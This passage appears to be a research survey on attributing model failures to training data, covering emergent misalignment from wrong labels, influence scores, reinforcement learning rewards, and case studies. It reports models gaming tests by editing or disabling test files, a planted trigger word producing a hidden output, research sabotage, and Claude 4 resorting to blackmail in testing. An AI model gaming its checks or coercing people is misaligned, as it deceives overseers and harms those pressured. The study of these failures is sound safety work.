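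Dubiński and colleagues found a limit to these repairs. After training on insecure code that users had requested, GPT-4.1 behaved well on standard questions. When they reworded the questions to look like requests for teaching material, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none for a model trained on secure code. If insecure code was the right answer to the training requests, this is unintended generalization from correct labels. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

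A cell in a two-by-two table can therefore be zero just because the test used the wrong prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25% when the model was instructed to format each answer as Python code. A developer who used only the standard questions would wrongly conclude that a few helpful conversations had prevented the misalignment.

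### Wrong answers that the model does not believe

The two-by-two experiment treats the labels and the learner as factors that a developer can change independently. Another recent result suggests that the harm from a wrong label depends on what the model has already learned.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire et al., 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports that contained nothing harmful. It sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness, from small slips to nonsense. For example, when the question is where to see the Eiffel Tower, one of the mildest answers is Madrid and one of the worst is that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

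In mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on the mildest errors, and over 60% were after training on the worst. Training on correct answers did not change the original rate. Within each subject, the model became more misaligned when trained on wrong answers to which the original model had assigned lower probability (correlations above 0.8 on the main test). All the answers in these five sets count as label errors, so counting wrong labels would not have predicted the difference.

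Wrongness and disbelief increase together in this experiment, so it cannot show which of them matters. A second experiment partly separates them. The researchers took 12 recent facts that the model knew and wrote two sets of training examples for a false version of each. They produced one set by instructing a model to assert the falsehood, and the other by describing to it a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. They removed the instruction and the description before training. Training on the coherent-world set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

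A truthfulness probe suggested that disbelief was the reason. Models that asserted the false claim but still represented the true fact as more believable were usually the most misaligned. For the sets written on instruction, the correlation was 0.96, with one exception, a false claim about Pluto. This is good evidence that the same false claim can do different amounts of harm, but weaker evidence that disbelief is the cause, because the researchers measured both belief and misalignment after training, and the two sets also differed in wording.

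If disbelief does cause the harm, correct labels could cause it too. A model trained before an election may confidently believe that the loser is still in office, so a true update would look false to it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise this possibility but have not tested it on events after a model's training data ended. If true updates had the same effect, checking the labels against the facts would find no errors.

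Screening the text would not have helped either. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false-fact datasets, and persona vectors (probes for character traits) gave similar scores to the two versions even though one did more harm. The researchers did not try influence scores, which can't be used before training because they need a behaviour to trace.

### The same data with different learners

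The counterpart of a relabelling test is to keep the data fixed and change the learner. The smallest such change is a new random seed, as in the experiment with 100 maze agents. Language models can also generalize differently when only the seed changes.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares ten versions of Pythia, a small open language model, that differ only in their pretraining seed. The researchers fine-tuned each version on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models had learned each fact separately but had never seen the two combined for the people in the questions. The versions with 410 million parameters scored between 0.30 and 0.54. All had trained on the same correct facts, so the low scores came from the learner. At a smaller size, training the worst version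 to imitate an internal layer of a better one raised its score to 0.40, compared with 0.26 for a control without that imitation.

Such differences do not necessarily disappear with more training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of models trained with different seeds first converge and then diverge. The predictions of larger models slowly converge again, but those of smaller models never do. The predictions agree less on rare words than on common ones.

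Seeds can make an even larger difference after fine-tuning. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned ten models that differed only in their seeds. The training data contained 90 harmless personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, among about 3,000 ordinary examples. Every example carried the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with a new instruction, "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of their answers.

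*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination. It then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question shifts the answer towards it. Each bias score was the difference between a model's answers to a question with and without the misleading element.

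Models that shared a pretrained starting point had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. The seed mattered too, but less. A developer who examined only the fine-tuning data would therefore probably miss the main source of these biases. Rosser and Lee suspected something similar about the habits they could not filter out of OLMo 3.

However, the experiment does not isolate an inductive bias. The two pretrained models differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, and neither set of instructions is a corrected version of the other. A model's starting weights count as part of the learner during fine-tuning, but earlier data produced them. An apparent tendency of the learner at one stage may therefore result from wrong labels, or from correct data, at a previous stage.

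### What a high influence score means when every label is wrong

Emergent misalignment is an unusual test for attribution because every training example can be wrong. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. The original model gave aligned answers to over 95% of the test questions, but after this training about 45% of its answers were misaligned.

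The researchers scored the examples with EK-FAC, using a judge-weighted query built from ten answers to each of 44 test questions. Then they removed parts of the data and retrained, using 12 combinations of initial weights and data order for each test.

Removing a random 20% of the advice made almost no difference to the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. When the researchers divided the data into tenths by influence and trained a model on each tenth, the more influential tenths generally produced more misalignment.

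These scores clearly measure part of the data's effect. But a low score did not indicate a correct label, since all the advice was bad. A developer who deleted only the high-scoring examples would have kept 80% of the label errors and most of the misalignment. Even a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than the full set. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% the researchers chose.

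The least influential examples also show how much an example's effect can depend on the rest of the data. Removing them from the full dataset increased misalignment, but training on the least influential 5% alone also raised it well above the original model's rate. These examples may have taught a milder form of the behaviour and, in the full dataset, diluted the more harmful examples. After training on the least influential 20%, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on everything.

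Another test separated whether an example is wrong from how much it influences the model. The researchers mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard, the classifier of harmful text, told the two apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 out of 1, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. The classifier is therefore better for finding wrong labels in this dataset. EK-FAC is at least as good for choosing which examples to remove, but its ranking should not serve as a list of errors.

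The most influential examples also differed between models, although every model that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned on the same datasets. For car advice, scores from most pairs of models were fairly similar, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, but for career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from different seeds of the same model were much more similar, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, far above the near-zero agreement that Lee and colleagues found for pretraining. Filtering OLMo's data by another model's scores usually had less effect than filtering it by OLMo's own.

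If a failure needs both the wrong labels and a tendency of the learner, we would expect an example's attribution score to differ between models. A high score means that the example, with its label, has a large effect on the model being tested. If the same example has a low score for another model, the label cannot be the whole explanation, because it hasn't changed.

Paulo and colleagues also tried to find out what made an example influential. They had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to be more influential, but only moderately so. Choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. They have no convincing explanation of why the most influential examples matter.

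### From influential examples to an explanation

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence, which measures a training example's effect on a probe for a trait such as malice instead of its effect on a single reply. They used four datasets in which half of the examples were bad, including insecure code and faulty mathematics. Removing the examples with the highest scores made the retrained models less malicious. Training on only the top 10–20% often produced much more malicious models than training on the full dataset.

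The result for insecure code shows why success in such a test is not enough to explain a failure. The model trained on the full mixture scored only about 1 out of 100 for malice, and training on the selected subset raised the score roughly tenfold. The selected examples could produce malice on their own, but they had produced hardly any in the full mixture. A high attribution score and a successful retraining test show what the examples can do when concentrated. To explain an existing failure, a developer has to remove them from the data that produced it and retrain.

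Kowal and colleagues also note that a list of influential examples does not show what made them influential. They grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, then added up the influence of the examples in each group. The groups with the most influence on the reply about violent revenge concerned oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of their influence came from the bad half of the data. Removing whole groups chosen this way changed the trait more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence functions.

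This gives a developer a hypothesis about the subject matter, which is easier to test than a list of unrelated texts. It still leaves open whether the labels in those groups are wrong, the model associates their subjects with malice, or both. Rewriting the answers while keeping the subjects the same would help distinguish these explanations.

Vetter and colleagues looked for the origin of the tendency itself. They compared models trained on good and bad advice and found features that were more active in those trained on bad advice, including some connected with manipulation and sarcasm. Increasing the activation of a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, without any bad training data, made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The capacity for broad misbehaviour was therefore present before fine-tuning, as one would expect if the learner contributes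 to the failure.

To find where these features came from, the researchers ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included stories about villains and accounts of domination and abuse. Such documents seem like a natural source of the features, so the researchers tested whether fine-tuning on them would make a model misaligned.

It did not. For three of the features, they paired selected documents with suitable questions and cleaned up the formatting. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.42% and the resulting model was mostly coherent. Under the same conditions, the rate was 3.96% for new questions and answers based on randomly chosen documents. Both the subject matter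 and the form of the text seem to matter, so even this part of the explanation involves an interaction.

Like other rankings by activations, this one does not estimate the effect of removing a document from training. Fine-tuning models on the top-ranked documents, without cleaning them up, made the corresponding feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. This suggests that the ranking did identify text related to the feature, but fine-tuning on that text was not enough to produce the behaviour.

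The failed fine-tuning test also does not rule out an effect of the documents. Thousands of villain stories in pretraining might help create a feature, even if later fine-tuning on a thousand more could not attach it to the assistant's behaviour. The models' pretraining data is not public, so Vetter and colleagues had to use a substitute, and the models may never have been trained on the top-ranked documents. Repeating pretraining without such documents would test their effect directly, but the researchers could not afford it.

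## Reinforcement learning, where the label is a reward

Most of the experiments described so far used a dataset that existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples. After each round of responses and rewards, the updated model generates the next round of responses.

Removing a response from an early round therefore changes the later rounds too. Suppose a model uses an odd phrase in 10% of its responses, and mistaken rewards in the first round raise this to 20%. If the model writes 1,000 responses in the second round, about 200 will contain the phrase instead of 100. A developer who removes the mistaken rewards but reuses the recorded second round still trains on the 100 or so extra examples. To undo the mistake fully, the developer has to let the model write the second round again.

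### How an early response affects later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define influence with these later effects included. They remove one example from one training step, continue training with new data from the changed model, and measure the difference in the final behaviour. Doing this for every example would take far too long, so they also derive an estimate. Suppose that removing the example shifts the model's parameters by δ. The next training step turns this shift into

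(I − ηH)δ + Bδ₀,

where η is the learning rate, H is the curvature of the loss on the current batch, and δ₀ is the shift at the start of the current round. The first term carries the shift forward through training on the same data. The second accounts for the different data that the shifted model would produce. To compute B, one multiplies the gradient of each new example by the rate at which its probability changes with the parameters.

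An example's effect can reverse over time. In a simulated moon landing, Liu and colleagues found actions that looked harmful within the current round but improved the agent over several rounds, and others that did the opposite.

The term for different data barely changed the results in Liu and colleagues' main test, two rounds of training with two simulated robots. The linear datamodeling scores for the two robots were 0.19 and 0.22 with or without the term, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. But two rounds give a habit little time to strengthen itself, and Liu and colleagues leave open when the term becomes dominant. All of these scores are far below the 0.97 that MAGIC reached on a short fine-tuning run.

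### One wrong reward changes the whole group

GRPO, the method that compares several responses to the same prompt, adds another complication. The update depends on each response's advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / s,

where Rᵢ is the response's reward, and R̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

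Suppose a group contains one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward function mistakenly gives one of the wrong answers a reward of 1 instead of 0. The table shows the advantages before and after three possible corrections.

| Change | Right answer | Wrong answer with mistaken reward | Each other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Response removed, other advantages kept | 1 | – | −1 |
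| Response removed, advantages recomputed | 1.41 | – | −0.71 |
| Reward corrected | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The mistaken reward reinforces a wrong answer and also weakens the reinforcement of the right one. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, the advantage of each rewarded answer is √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of rewarded and unrewarded answers. Any change in those numbers therefore changes every advantage in the group. Removing the response without recomputing the advantages leaves the other answers with the wrong advantages. Correcting the reward, unlike removing the response, also teaches the model to avoid the wrong answer.

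*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that when one response in a group of G has an inflated reward, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) as the error grows, while the advantages of all the others approach −1/√(G − 1). The differences among those other advantages disappear, so the model no longer learns which of the other responses were better.

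If the mistaken reward in the example were 8 instead of 1, the right answer would have an advantage of −0.37, so training would make it less likely even though its own reward was correct. An influence score could accurately identify that response as harmful, but a developer who checked its reward would find no error.

### Correcting one reward or the whole reward function

As with ordinary labels, removing a response tests the combined effect of the response and its reward, while correcting the reward tests only the effect of the mistake. Neither change fixes the reward function, so it will make the same mistake when the model writes a similar response in the next round. The final model may then hardly change, even if the reward function caused the failure.

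To test the reward function itself, a developer has to correct it and rerun training from the start, with the model writing new responses in every round. This test cannot identify which responses mattered. It also requires a function that gives the intended rewards, which developers may not know how to write. Since reinforcement learning runs vary a lot, they would need to repeat the comparison with several random seeds.

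In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task whose intended reward is easy to compute. The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target and write its answer in a program file, but it can also edit the file that tests the answer. The training reward depends only on whether the tests pass, so the model can earn it by making the tests accept any answer. The researchers separately recorded whether the arithmetic was right, but did not use this in training.

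Only two of the eight models trained directly on the faulty reward learned to exploit it. The researchers then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the same reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of those solutions were cheats. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the tests, so the fault in the reward had also let these wrong labels into the fine-tuning data. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its answers, while Llama 3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

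Khalifa and colleagues then removed the cheating solutions, fewer than 200, and repeated the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero even though the reward function still had the same fault, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than under any other repair they tried. In other runs, they kept the cheating solutions and lowered the reward for cheating, which reduced the cheating rate to below 20%.

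This failure depended on earlier wrong labels, the faulty reward and the model, much as emergent misalignment depends on both the labels and the learner. A developer who applied attribution only to the reinforcement learning data would have found many cheating responses that the model had written itself, but not the earlier solutions that started the cheating.

The way a model cheats may indicate where the cheating came from. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, nearly always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that had learned to cheat from the reward alone, always changed the target number to one it could reach. But the models also differ in size, which could also explain the difference in how they cheat.

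### Attribution within a single round

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem of changing data by analysing one round at a time. They study PPO (proximal policy optimization), in which a second network, the critic, predicts the expected reward. The advantage is an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted.

For each recorded action, they use TracIn's dot products to estimate its effect on a chosen target. The target can be the probability of one particular action. It can also be a stand-in for total reward,

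f(θ) = average of log π(a | s) · Â(s, a),

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and Â is the estimated advantage. The average covers the actions recorded in that round. It rises when the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions with positive advantages.

The records that these scores identified as most harmful tended to have inaccurate advantages. Hu and colleagues checked this in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid, by replaying the game many times from the same position and move and averaging the results. In many of the harmful records, a bad move had a positive advantage or a good move had a negative one, and the errors were often large.

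These mistakes were in the learner's own estimates of how good its moves had been. They were not label errors, because the game's rewards were correct. The replays could reveal the mistakes because they used those same rewards as the standard of correctness, so they would not have revealed a mistake in the rewards themselves.

The influence scores probably wouldn't reveal a faulty reward function either, since the target f also depends on the recorded rewards. If the function rewards cheating, a response that cheats successfully will look helpful.

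*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) instead uses an outside standard, the average gradient of a set of answers and explanations that people preferred. The method compares each response's gradient with this average and discards responses whose gradients point the other way. This can catch a response that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which a reward based only on the final answer would miss. The method improved accuracy on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning questions in nearly every comparison. However, sound reasoning that differs a lot from the preferred explanations might get a low score.

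Influence can also change as a behaviour develops. In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues traced how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those where slowing down had turned out well or other actions had turned out badly, almost regardless of the traffic. Later, the influential records increasingly came from situations similar to the one being tested. The same behaviour could therefore seem to come from a crude preference for slowing down or from a sensible response to traffic, depending on which training round a developer examined.

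Hu and colleagues used the scores to discard harmful records in each round, which let the agent match ordinary training in 20–67% fewer rounds. They acknowledge that the scores can't be clearly interpreted as the effect of removing a record from training as a whole. The experiment shows that the scores can help an agent learn faster, which is a different task from finding the origin of a finished model's behaviour.

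### Tracing a planted behaviour

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether attribution can find such an origin by planting a behaviour with a known cause. Its test suite is called BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to say "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". The model first had a short round of supervised training on ten examples of the behaviour, to give reinforcement learning a starting point. Nautiyal then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200, half of all responses were eligible for a bonus reward of 8, which they earned if they contained QZXBT.

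The evidence that the bonuses mattered comes from an earlier, closely matched setup in which they continued throughout training. Retraining without the responses that had earned a bonus lowered the rate of the behaviour by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 for three random seeds (seven, three and six of the 20 test prompts). Removing the same number of other responses did not change the rate.

For the first seed, the model still produced QZXBT on about 65% of the test prompts after the removal, probably because of the supervised warm-up. The test also did not separate the effect of the responses from that of their bonuses. To do that, Nautiyal would have had to keep the responses and cancel the bonuses.

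Nautiyal then tested several gradient-based methods on the main setup. The methods first had to pick out the training steps that contained the responsible responses. The table shows their precision, the share of selected responses that were actually responsible.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
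| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to QZXBT, beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds. This works because the advantage depends on differences in reward within a group. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A bonus for one response makes the rewards differ, so steps with bonuses tend to have larger gradients, whatever the bonuses are for.

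The methods mostly found the steps in which the model was learning something. A developer who saw only the first row might conclude that they had traced the behaviour, but among the early steps with any learning, every method did about as well as chance. This was partly unavoidable, because the analysis gave all the responses in a step the same gradient and so could not distinguish them.

Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each response. The training logs had not kept the original text, so Nautiyal used new responses from a copy of the model saved at step 100. By then, 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT, and a response without it was unusual for the model. As a result, the model's average confidence in its own words (its fluency) predicted whether a response contained QZXBT at least as well as any gradient method.

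Controlling for fluency did not give a stable result. In the next table, a score of 1 means that every response with QZXBT ranks above every response without it, and 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking after controlling for fluency | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

The result was unstable even for one trained model. When Nautiyal sampled new responses from the seed 1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which could be chance. A developer with one run and one set of responses could have concluded that the method worked or that it did not.

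Nautiyal found one signal on all three seeds. The gradient for QZXBT alone, without the rest of the response, aligned with the gradient for the same word in other real responses. The cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, where 0 means no alignment. When the second gradient instead came from the word artificially placed at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero on two seeds and negative on the third. In a whole response, the gradients from the other words probably hide this signal.

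Scoring individual words or passages may therefore work better than scoring whole responses. But the experiment did not show that such scoring would identify the responsible training responses, and it used a made-up word that a text search could find, whereas sycophancy and similar behaviours have no single word to search for. The model was also small and first learned the behaviour from supervised examples, so the results may not carry over to larger models or to behaviours that arise from rewards alone.

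### A diagnosis without influence scores

OpenAI used simpler methods to find the source of its models' creature metaphors. It first measured the habit in November 2025, soon after releasing GPT-5.1, and found that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins 2.75 times as often as before. After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, an analysis of user traffic showed that the "Nerdy" personality, a style that users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

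That figure shows where to look, but it doesn't show that a reward was wrong. The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness. A model could have used more creature metaphors just by following those instructions.

The evidence for a reward error is the audit mentioned earlier, which OpenAI carried out using its coding agent, Codex. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for answers with creature words than for other answers to the same task. If these words made no difference to the reward, we would expect about 50%. Comparing answers to the same task makes it less likely that the result is due to some subjects leading to both creature words and high rewards, though the answers with creature words may also have been more playful in other ways.

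OpenAI describes these rewards as unintentionally high, which would make them label errors. But it also says that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. The designers might have approved of many of the rewarded answers individually and objected only to the repetition. A reward function that scores each response separately cannot detect repetition across responses.

OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, both with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions quadrupled with the instructions, they also roughly quadrupled without them, although from a different starting level. This is good evidence that the model generalized the habit to conversations where training had not rewarded it.

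Later training may have spread the habit further. Developers sometimes reuse a model's responses as sample answers for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its habit in ordinary conversations could therefore have come partly from sample answers that contained the metaphors. If the designers did not want the metaphors in those answers, the answers would themselves be label errors.

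OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward that favoured the creatures, and filtered the training data for creature words. Its account does not report the separate effect of each change. To measure how much the reward and the recycled answers each contributed, OpenAI would have had to train one model with only the reward corrected and another with only the fine-tuning data filtered.

The diagnosis relied on comparing the reward function's scores for similar answers and measuring the behaviour where the reward did not apply, and did not require estimating any single response's influence. The creature words made both the comparison and the measurement easy. For a less visible habit, a developer would first need a reliable way to recognize it.

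### Behaviour that rewards failed to correct

After Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in testing, Anthropic had to consider whether the model had learned this from its rewards or whether the rewards had merely failed to remove it. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in the safety training. They suggest that the model fell back on its pretraining, treating the test scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaving like an AI in science fiction.

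Two experiments support this. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the safety training was tied to the Claude character. The researchers also trained models on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

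The second result shows that pretraining-style documents can change the behaviour, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail. Good examples could reduce blackmail whatever its cause, just as adding data fixed the CoinRun agent without showing that the old data were wrong.

The evidence against faulty rewards is also stronger for some parts of training than for others. The further reinforcement learning that made models better behaved used only tasks meant to make them harmless. The improvement is good evidence that those tasks did not reward blackmail, but much weaker evidence about the rest of Claude's training, such as the tasks meant to improve its abilities. A stronger test would continue training on the ability tasks alone and measure whether misbehaviour rose.

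One result also suggests that the rewards would have been wrong if such situations had come up more often. When the researchers selected training transcripts using the preference model that supplied rewards for Claude, the results were worse than when they used a language model instructed to check for misbehaviour. They think the preference model was bad at assessing conduct in these scenarios. But nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, so the preference model would seldom have had to assess such conduct. Correcting its assessments without adding new situations would probably have done little to prevent the blackmail.
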